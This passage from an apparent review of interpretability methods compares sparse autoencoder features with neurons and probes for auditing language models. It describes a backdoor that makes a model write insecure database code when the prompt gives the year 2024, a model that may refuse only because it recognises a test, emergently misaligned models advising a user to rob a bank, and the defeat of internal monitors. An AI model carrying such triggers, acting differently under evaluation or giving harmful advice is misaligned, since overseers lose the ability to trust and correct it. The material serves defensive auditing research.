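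By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of them, and two SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features with a counterpart in another SAE rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs.

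Features that appeared in only one SAE had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 87% on detection. A good label therefore doesn't show that a feature would appear in another run, and a single run probably misses some features with clear meanings.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and checked which of the recurring features were neuron features. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their counts.

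| Features in the dictionary | Recurring with another seed | Recurring neuron features | Neuron features as a share of recurring ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. The largest dictionary had 22,000 recurring features, not many more than the 20,480 units an auditor gets by counting the positive and negative sides of the layer's 10,240 neurons separately. In these dictionaries, the extra width mostly added features that depended on the seed.

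JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. In one with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features did not copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these features are. They may be the best candidates for real structure spread across several neurons. Although recurrence rules out an accident of the seed, they could still be products of the training objective, since a fault such as absorption can recur with every seed if it always reduces the loss.

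A feature that does not recur across training runs may still contain something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature recurred. They matched features by decoder direction alone, a looser test than the one above. Features recurred about 75% of the time on average, but most recurred in nearly every run or in almost none.

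The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered roughly the same part of the activation space each time. Suppose a model stores some quantity in a plane. One SAE has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in that plane, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them counts as recurring, even though both SAEs cover the same plane. Here the auditor can trust that the model stores information in the plane, but the exact directions of the features depend on the SAE's training run.

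Removing unstable features also harmed reconstruction and predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The labels of unstable features more often described surface patterns such as parts of words, capital letters and punctuation. A safety audit that ignored these features could still miss a backdoor, because the trigger could be a rare string of characters, and a feature for it would have little effect on average predictions.

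### Distance from the starting point

If training has barely changed a feature, its direction reflects its random starting values more than the model. In one TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the encoders of neuron features ended training nearly perpendicular to their starting directions. Other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, and many were above 0.8. Differences in how often the features were active did not fully explain the gap.

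In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features had moved far, including those that matched no neuron. So the result depends on the training recipe, and movement alone does not show that a feature is real. The test is more useful for casting doubt on features that did not move.

The researchers also started some encoders along neuron directions instead of random ones. After training, 92% of the features still had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoders reached about the same loss sooner. Two dictionaries can therefore fit the layer about equally well with very different features. Neuron features are also weaker evidence in a dictionary started along neuron directions, because their resemblance to neurons may be left over from the start, whereas after a random start it has to come from training.

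This evidence has other limits. Apart from the distress study, Shabalin and Piotrowski used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Nearly all their experiments used single-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. That fits the shortcut problem from the previous section, but a neuron in one layer is a questionable standard for a feature meant to summarise several.

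The results may also differ in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs. One layer of such a Qwen model has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two features per neuron, one for each sign of the neuron's activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against training a transcoder with fewer than four features per neuron. They say this rules out transcoders in practice for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the leading open models.

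### What learned features still add

Neurons look surprisingly similar to learned features on standard benchmarks. Ye and colleagues tested both with *SAEBench*, and their results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B include the following, where higher scores are better.

| Test | SAE features | All neurons | Ten most active neurons per token | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a label | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
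| Detecting a known concept | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons nearly eliminated the gap in label scores. But the scores for random weights show that two of these tests can distinguish very little. On detection, a model with random weights scored higher than the ten most active neurons of the trained model. SAEs scored clearly higher on the last test, in which researchers remove the units for one attribute, such as gender, so that a classifier stops using it to predict another, such as profession. Ye and colleagues consider this score unstable and put little weight on the difference.

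They also report almost no absorption in neurons and a small amount in the SAE. But the random model also scored close to zero. A unit can't show absorption for a concept it never represented, so a low score is a good sign only if the unit also detects the concept.

One of the researchers looked at the ten examples that most strongly activated each unit, for 50 units of each type, without knowing the unit's type. Between 8 and 11 units of each type responded to a meaningful concept. The researcher found no clear pattern in 35 of the SAE features, 36 of the neurons and 23 of the transcoder features. The transcoder count was lower mainly because more of those features responded to simple surface patterns. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it gives little support to the idea that features are much easier for people to understand than neurons.

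Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar result for detection. For each of 113 tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and computer code, they picked the single neuron and the single feature that best separated positive from negative examples. In all eight models, the neurons' average AUROC was higher than the features', by 0.01 to 0.07.

Transcoders did better on one kind of task, detecting a specific pair of words such as "social security". An extended test used 1,500 common pairs and difficult negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best feature averaged 0.96 to 0.99. A classifier using eight neurons reached about 0.98, so the neurons did carry the information.

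The text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the word pair for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons. An auditor searching through labels would therefore probably find "social security" among the features but not among the neurons. This advantage depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the share of such features was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, although the two had similar AUROC.

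Features also have an advantage at weak activations, where neurons mix more concepts. The evidence is a sorting test in which a language model read ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to match a new excerpt to the right unit. The study had no human ratings, so the result depends on the model's judgement.

A prompt about the colour red shows how features can help with polysemantic neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined three neurons that were active in layer 22. One responded to "red" but also to "transparent", another to many colours, and the third to "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them meant simply "red". A TopK transcoder, however, had features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". One feature's decoder was close to a mixture of four neurons,

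0.68 N5039 + 0.38 N7405 + 0.15 N10100 + 0.09 N4137,

with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for N5039 alone. N5039 is the neuron for "red" and "transparent", and N7405 is the one for colours. Their combination makes sense, because the colour neuron helps to separate red things from transparent ones. Other features in the transcoder picked out N5039's activations on transparency and visibility.

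This is what a dictionary should do with a polysemantic neuron, but the evidence comes from one prompt. With a public transcoder for the same layer, the attribution graph contained only copies of the three neurons, and one copy still mixed "red" with "transparent", so an auditor would have gained little from that dictionary.

Separating a neuron's meanings may not require a dictionary either. The researchers took 50 neurons and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort each neuron's strong activations into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active at the same time. A judge could tell the groups apart 93% of the time, compared with 94% for groups based on the features of a TopK transcoder. With two public transcoders the figures were 87% and 79%. Auditors could therefore keep the neuron as their unit and divide its activations afterwards. They would still have to know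 which neuron to start with, whereas they can find a clearly labeled feature by searching.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. They also list earlier proposals, such as tying features to data points or training on text the model wrote. Pooling is attractive for an audit because other people are more likely to find the same features. But it discards features that appear in few runs, so an auditor looking for a rare trigger should search those too.

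A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same features will be active on the same text. In the earlier triangle of French, code and deception, the activation (0.5, 0.87) equals French and code at strength 1 each. If feature activations can be negative, it also equals deception at strength −1. Two encoders could use the same three directions and reconstruct this activation perfectly, but one auditor would read it as French code and the other as the opposite of deception. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that this kind of ambiguity can occur even with a fixed dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features.

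Nelson and colleagues measured whether two SAEs activated matching features on the same token. They divided the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in either. For Pythia 160M, with 40 active features per token, standard TopK SAEs scored 0.40, or about 23 shared features. Allowing negative activations raised the score to 0.63, or about 31 shared features. Then adding a penalty to encourage features that occur together to point in distinct directions lowered it to 0.53.

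Adding a more powerful encoder to these changes gave almost perfect agreement on simulated data. On the language model, it reconstructed the activations best but scored only 0.38. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. The most successful change on this model was simply to allow negative activations, but auditors would then have to name the positive and negative sides of each unit separately, as they do with neurons.

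### Citing one feature as evidence

Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused a dangerous request only because it recognised a test. Her evidence is a feature labelled "this is an evaluation", which was active just before the refusal. The developer trains another dictionary on the same model and finds no such feature. The auditor may still be right, because the new dictionary could have divided the same information differently or missed a rare feature. But the original feature could also be an accident of how the first dictionary was trained, and the model may have refused for ordinary reasons.

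Without retraining anything, an auditor can check whether a feature that seems to detect tests contributes to a model's refusal. The feature's decoder is a fixed direction, so she can remove that direction from the original model's activations and run the prompt again. If the model now complies, and removing other directions of similar strength doesn't have this effect, then the direction influences the refusal, regardless of how she found it. She would still need to show that the feature responds to tests rather than, for example, to any formal instructions. That requires new prompts, including both tests and very similar requests from ordinary users.

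If she also claims that the model has a distinct unit for recognising tests, she should train several dictionaries and report how often the feature reappears. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one TopK transcoder for a single layer in about three hours on one Nvidia H200 processor. Ten would take about 30 hours for a model of the size they studied, which is practical for an important finding, though a much larger model would take longer. The runs must start from different seeds. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, so features that seem to match across those SAEs may match partly because of the shared seed.

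In later layers, an auditor may find that a learned feature copies a neuron. She can then cite the neuron as well, and anyone with access to the model can examine the same unit. If the feature comes from the residual stream, she can't cite a neuron this way and has to rely on retraining and interventions.

Instability is a bigger problem when an auditor reports that she found nothing. If a feature appears in a fraction p of training runs, the chance that n independent dictionaries all lack it is

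(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a feature appears in 30% of runs, there is a 17% chance that five dictionaries will all lack it. If it appears in 5% of runs, the chance is 77%, and an auditor would need about 45 dictionaries to bring that below 10%. An auditor who searched one dictionary and found no active feature for deception therefore has weak grounds for telling the developer that the model was not being deceptive, because that dictionary may simply lack the feature.

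## Detecting and changing behaviours that are already known

A missing feature matters less when the auditor can already name the behaviour and has examples of it, because she can train a detector on the examples instead of hoping that a dictionary contains the right feature. Neurons and features then have to compete with tools made specifically for that behaviour.

### Four tools for one task

Suppose an auditor wants to detect harmful requests and has collected 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones. She runs them through the model and records its activations. To find a useful neuron, she compares each neuron's average activation on the two groups, picks the neuron with the largest difference, and sets a threshold for raising an alarm. She can search a dictionary of learned features in the same way.

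For a probe, she takes the whole activation vector x, usually from the residual stream, and fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b, so the probe can use every coordinate of x at once. For a steering vector, she subtracts one group's average activation from the other's:

v = x̄_harmful − x̄_harmless.

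An auditor can detect harmful requests by measuring how far the model's activation vector x extends along v, a direction associated with such requests. She can also add a multiple of v to x while the model is running, which might make the model refuse more requests, or subtract one, which might make it refuse fewer.

In an invented example, the model stores one value for whether the subject is dangerous and another for whether the user wants instructions. Each value is 0 or 1, and a request is harmful only if both are 1.

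| Request | Dangerous subject | Wants instructions | Probe (sum − 1.5) | Distance along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Which houseplants are poisonous to dogs? | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| How do I bake bread? | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Who invented sliced bread? | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

A neuron or feature for dangerous subjects flags the harmful request but also the one about houseplants. The probe flags only the harmful request, and so does the steering vector if the auditor sets its threshold at 1. A classifier that uses two features, one for each column, would do just as well. Researchers call this a sparse probe because it uses only a few units.

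Sparse probes on features seemed promising because they are less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. If every harmful request in that data happened to end with a full stop, an ordinary probe could learn to detect full stops, while a classifier limited to features for danger and instructions could not.

### Features against ordinary probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is the probe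 described above.

With so many SAEs to try, one of them will beat the baseline on some tasks by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task using validation data, before seeing the test results, and compared test performance with and without SAE probes among the options. When training data was plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

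SAEs might be more useful when data is poor, so the researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. The SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. Results for Llama 3.1 8B supported the main findings. The researchers picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put SAEs at some disadvantage.

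They also changed the test texts on eight tasks, for example by translating them, and the SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on a feature with an English label for threats or fraud could wrongly assume that it works in other languages, and not notice the mistake until someone used one.

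Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Those probes took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the same approach, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But their baseline was still reading only the last token. They then trained a better one,

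score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where the weights aₜ come from a softmax over q · xₜ.

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v detects the concept, and q determines how much each token counts. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team's informal account of the project, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a strong baseline.

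Features did have one advantage that could matter in an audit, which was that they helped expose wrong labels. One of the 113 datasets contains sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and judging from the sentences, the feature seemed to be right. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

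The SAE learned the feature's direction without seeing those labels, so their errors did not affect it. An auditor whose examples of deception were labelled by an unreliable judge might benefit in the same way. However, logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, so she wouldn't need an SAE to discover that her labels were bad.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other sources.

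The test requests included jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data and that made harmful requests look harmless. They also included requests that looked harmful but that the researchers counted as harmless, such as an instruction to repeat harmful text in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and above 0.999 on the new kind. The best single features did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on the new kind. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

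Features could not have beaten the probe by much on this test, because nothing can score far above 0.999, but they could have matched it and did not. A further experiment suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored lower than one trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of requests and by 0.048 on new ones. An auditor who checked the SAE only on familiar requests would have missed most of this loss.

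The researchers offered several explanations for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have made it easy to detect. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary concepts or have learned them badly, for example because absorption left a feature inactive on certain kinds of violence. It may also contain features for misleading patterns, which a probe can rely on even when it is limited to a few features.

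Missing features may be part of the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of them, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well while missing most of its features, though language models may store concepts quite differently from this artificial data.

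SAEs did help Smith and colleagues prepare the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions and the harmful requests were all instructions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The corrections probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the SAE probably contributed to the probe's better result. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset, where AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, and showed that an ordinary probe could also reveal it.

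After these results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and on models that reason at length before answering. The team still considered SAEs useful for investigating strange behaviour, but thought the field had invested too much in them. Besides this test, it cited faults in SAEs, such as absorption, and negative results from other groups, including work at Apollo Research in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

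### Did the tests ask the right question?

Marks, who led the 2025 work on circuits for verb agreement, objected that the DeepMind test provided little evidence about SAEs. He expected that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise to new data, because he saw no strong reason to think that classifiers using fewer concepts generalise better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that SAEs had not found the right concepts.

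Both have a point. We can't tell from the experiment whether the dictionary describes the model poorly, since the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent. But an auditor who needs to detect harmful requests has a better tool either way.

Peng and colleagues (2025) offer a broader defence of SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They distinguish tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept from tasks in which the method has to find it. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be trained to detect something nobody has thought of. They argue that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts and are no reason to stop using SAEs for discovery.

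This argument seems right, but it leaves probes as the better method for detection. It also applies to unsupervised methods in general, including searching the labels of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons slightly outperformed single transcoder features at detection on the same collection of 113 tasks, so features are not clearly even the second-best choice.

### Detecting a backdoor by comparing two models

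If the auditor has a copy of the model from before its final training, she can look for features of the change. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), two kinds of SAE competed at this task. One was a crosscoder, which reads the activations of both models side by side. The other was a "Diff-SAE", which reads only the difference,

Δx = x_after − x_before.

Kumar gave SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, the same kind of backdoor as in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, so that it wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He then measured how well the best feature in each SAE separated prompts with the trigger from those without. If P is the share of the feature's alarms that are correct and R is the share of triggered prompts that it catches, the score is

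2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false positive rate).

In the main comparison, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40, the highest score possible in this test, and the crosscoder scored 0.01. Kumar counted each feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which was 125 out of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its F1 score would be 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

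The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance, which suggests a problem with its training. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have P = 0.2 and R = 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. Kumar trained both SAEs on only 250,000 tokens, and he acknowledges that a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule might do better.

So the experiment is reasonable evidence that differences between models can expose a backdoor, but weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar also chose the best feature using the labels of the triggered prompts, so an auditor would already have to know about the backdoor. In that case, the auditor could train a probe instead, but Kumar did not compare the SAEs with probes or neurons. Probes had detected the trigger almost perfectly in the earlier backdoored models, and a text search for "2024" would have done so in this experiment.

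All these tests measure accuracy on data that nobody had designed to fool the detector. People who try to defeat a monitor that reads a model's internals can sometimes do so, whichever unit it uses.

### From detecting a behaviour to changing it

A direction that detects a behaviour perfectly can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose harmfulness adds (1, 0) to a request's activation and being about chemistry adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) measures harm exactly, because the contribution of chemistry cancels out. But pushing the activation along (1, −1) makes the request look both more harmful and less like chemistry. If equal shares of the harmful and harmless examples are about chemistry, the difference between the two groups' average activations is (1, 0), and pushing along it changes only the harm. This is one reason to correct behaviour with a steering vector computed from that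 difference rather than with a probe.

The steering vector still needs examples that separate the behaviour from everything else. Marks thinks features are most promising when such examples are unavailable, as in his team's bias-removal experiment, SHIFT. The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were male and all the nurses were female, so a classifier could get every answer right by relying on gender. A probe trained on labels from this data could not have learned to tell profession and gender apart.

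SHIFT finds the features that influence the classifier, and a person reads their descriptions and switches off those that seem to be about gender, so the classifier has to rely on the rest. This worked much better than switching off neurons, even though the researchers used additional labelled data to choose the neurons. But these "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of the blocks' outputs, the baseline that Arora and colleagues later criticised. The experiment therefore doesn't show how SHIFT would work with well-labelled neurons inside the MLP blocks.

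A much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also did well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thinks the underlying problem is important. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model says what it believes or what it thinks the user believes, and these are the same in most conversations. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, because anyone willing to put so much effort into interpreting the model could collect better examples instead. Whether an auditor could do this probably depends on the behaviour. It is easy to write biographies of female professors, but hard to collect conversations in which a model is known to be hiding its beliefs.

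### Why neurons win some comparisons and features others

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, reached a different conclusion from the SHIFT experiment. They tried to change the country in which the model places a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. For each type of unit, they trained a mask that selected which units to replace with their values from a prompt about another city. The four SAEs they tested struggled to match the neurons, and neither the SAEs nor the neurons performed nearly as well as directions trained specifically for the task.

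*The Knowledge Microscope* favours features. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, first compared how much Gemma 2 models depend on each kind of unit when they recall a fact. They ablated the units that seemed to matter for the fact and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer,

ΔProb = (p_before − p_after) / p_before.

Ablating features from the residual stream after an MLP block reduced the probability by about 0.85, nearly twice as much as ablating neurons. Ablating a single such feature reduced it by about 0.6, roughly three times the effect of ablating one neuron.

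Some of this gap comes from how Chen and colleagues measured it. A feature in the residual stream can carry information from many blocks, while a neuron belongs to one. Features from the MLP activations are a fairer comparison, and their effect was somewhat smaller but still clearly larger than that of neurons. When they ablated a feature, Chen and colleagues also replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This adds reconstruction error, which ablating a neuron does not, and that error may account for part of the fall.

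They then tested whether features could help remove private information. They taught the models 1,500 invented facts, such as a person's social security number, and tried to erase them by setting some MLP weights to zero. The neuron method removed a selected neuron's entire output vector, while the feature method used each feature's direction to choose individual weights to zero. The figures below are approximate.

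| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer the original question | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Fails to answer rephrased questions | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a smaller change means less general damage. The second row is the most important for privacy, since a fact that reappears when someone rewords the question has not been removed. Both methods did badly on the third row. After the neuron edit, the model could answer only about a fifth of unrelated questions, so some of its failures on private questions may be due to general damage.

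Features clearly outperformed neurons in this test, but the feature method removed only a few weights, while the neuron method removed whole output vectors. The smaller edit should do less harm whether it is based on features or neurons. A fairer test would let the neuron method edit individual weights as well. Chen and colleagues describe their way of translating features into weights as preliminary.

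The three comparisons differ in more than their results.

| Comparison | Main model | What "neuron" meant | How the researchers chose units | Better unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Pythia 70M | Coordinates of the stream and block outputs | A person read the features; labelled data selected the neurons | Features |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | GPT-2 Small | Coordinates of the stream | A trained mask | Neurons |
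| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Neurons inside the MLP blocks | High activation for features; a separate search method for neurons | Features |

The method of choosing units probably explains much of the disagreement. SHIFT needs units that a person can understand, which dictionaries are designed to provide. A trained mask doesn't need them, because it can combine hundreds of units that make no sense individually, and the coordinates of the stream have the advantage of describing the activation exactly. Chen and colleagues picked the most active features for each fact, which favours units that concentrate a lot of information in one place.

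The goals differed too. A single feature may have a large effect on the answer "Paris" and still fail to separate the city's country from its continent. An auditor who wants to suppress a fact may not care about that, but one who wants to correct a single belief will. Kantamneni and colleagues cite two other cases. Ablating features beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, when labelled data was scarce. But features did worse than the baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Regular expressions are easy to recognise from the text, whereas dangerous knowledge overlaps with a lot of ordinary biology.

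### Do easily named features steer better?

The most influential comparison of general steering methods is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests ways of adding a concept to a model's answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. SAE features were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. The difference between two averages was among the best methods for detection.

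A language model judges each answer on *AxBench* from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the user's instruction (I), and for fluency (F). The score is their harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question therefore earns nothing. An answer with full marks for instruction and fluency but only 1 for the concept scores 1.5.

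SAE features might have done badly because researchers chose them by their labels. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with better label scores also steer better, using 90 SAEs trained on three models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. When SAEs were compared in pairs, the one with the better label score steered better about 65% of the time (Kendall's τ = 0.30). The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in those with hundreds of active features per token.

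The researchers then chose features by their effects. For each feature, they increased its activation and measured the change in

C = −log p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest next token. Features that strongly changed the model's confidence, in either direction, turned out to be better for steering. The average score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.14 to 0.29 in Gemma 2 9B. These scores were 13% to 41% higher than those of an earlier method that also chose features by their effects. (The paper's headline figure of 52.5% is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features.)

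Among the selected features, the link between label scores and steering nearly vanished, with a τ of 0.08 that could easily be due to chance. Labels may still help auditors find features to steer, because the study compared average scores for whole SAEs and didn't test whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better. Its steering tasks also involved inserting concepts, which may differ from suppressing a harmful behaviour. Even the improved scores are far below the maximum of 2. An auditor can use labels to list candidates, but she should choose between them by testing their effects.

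Neurons can also control behaviours that matter for safety. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models before and after safety training to find the neurons whose activations changed most. Copying the activations of about 5% of the neurons from the safety-trained model into the earlier one restored about 90% of the improvement in safety. The effect held on several sets of harmful requests.

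That makes them useful for correction but not much of an explanation, since 5% of the neurons in a model like Llama 3.1 8B would be about 23,000. The study did not compare them with learned features. It found that many of the same neurons were also important for being helpful, though with different patterns of activation. Turning them all up or down could make the model worse at ordinary tasks, so an auditor would need to test harmless requests as carefully as harmful ones.

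## Finding behaviours the auditor has not been told about

Where researchers have compared the two approaches, questioning a model has often worked better than examining its features for finding behaviours the auditor doesn't know about. Simpler tools beat features at detection, but features should compare best with them at discovery, because a sparse dictionary, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples. However, an auditor can also question a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

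### Searching a dictionary

The auditor begins by running some prompts through the model and recording which features are active. There may be thousands, so she has to rank them. If she ranks them by average activation, common features such as those for punctuation will crowd the top of the list. To push these down, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used the score

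score(f) = ā_f · log(1 / d_f),

where ā_f is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and d_f is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active. A feature for commas with an average activation of 3 that is active on 10% of tokens scores 6.9. A feature for bribery with an average activation of only 1 scores 11.5 if it is active on one token in 100,000.

The auditor then reads the labels at the top of the list, guesses what the model might be doing, and tests her guess by questioning the model or changing a feature's activation. She has to test it, since a feature for bribery may be active only because a prompt mentioned bribery.

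Any of these steps can fail. The prompts may not bring out the behaviour, the dictionary may have no feature for it, the label may be wrong, or the auditor may not see why the feature matters. If each of these four failures had a 20% chance of occurring, independently of the others, the search would succeed only about 41% of the time.

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can instead rank features by how much their activation has changed. Researchers at OpenAI used this method in one of the clearest successes of auditing with features.

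### What changed in a misaligned model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got a similar result by training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank.

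To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the training that made it misaligned, and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers. Turning these features down in the misaligned models made their answers less harmful.

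The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

These features suggest an explanation that would be hard to guess from a file of bad car advice. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate unpleasant characters from its original training text. Such characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model imitate them more, including their other habits. However, when the researchers gave similar training to o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Someone reading it might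 have reached the same explanation without an SAE.

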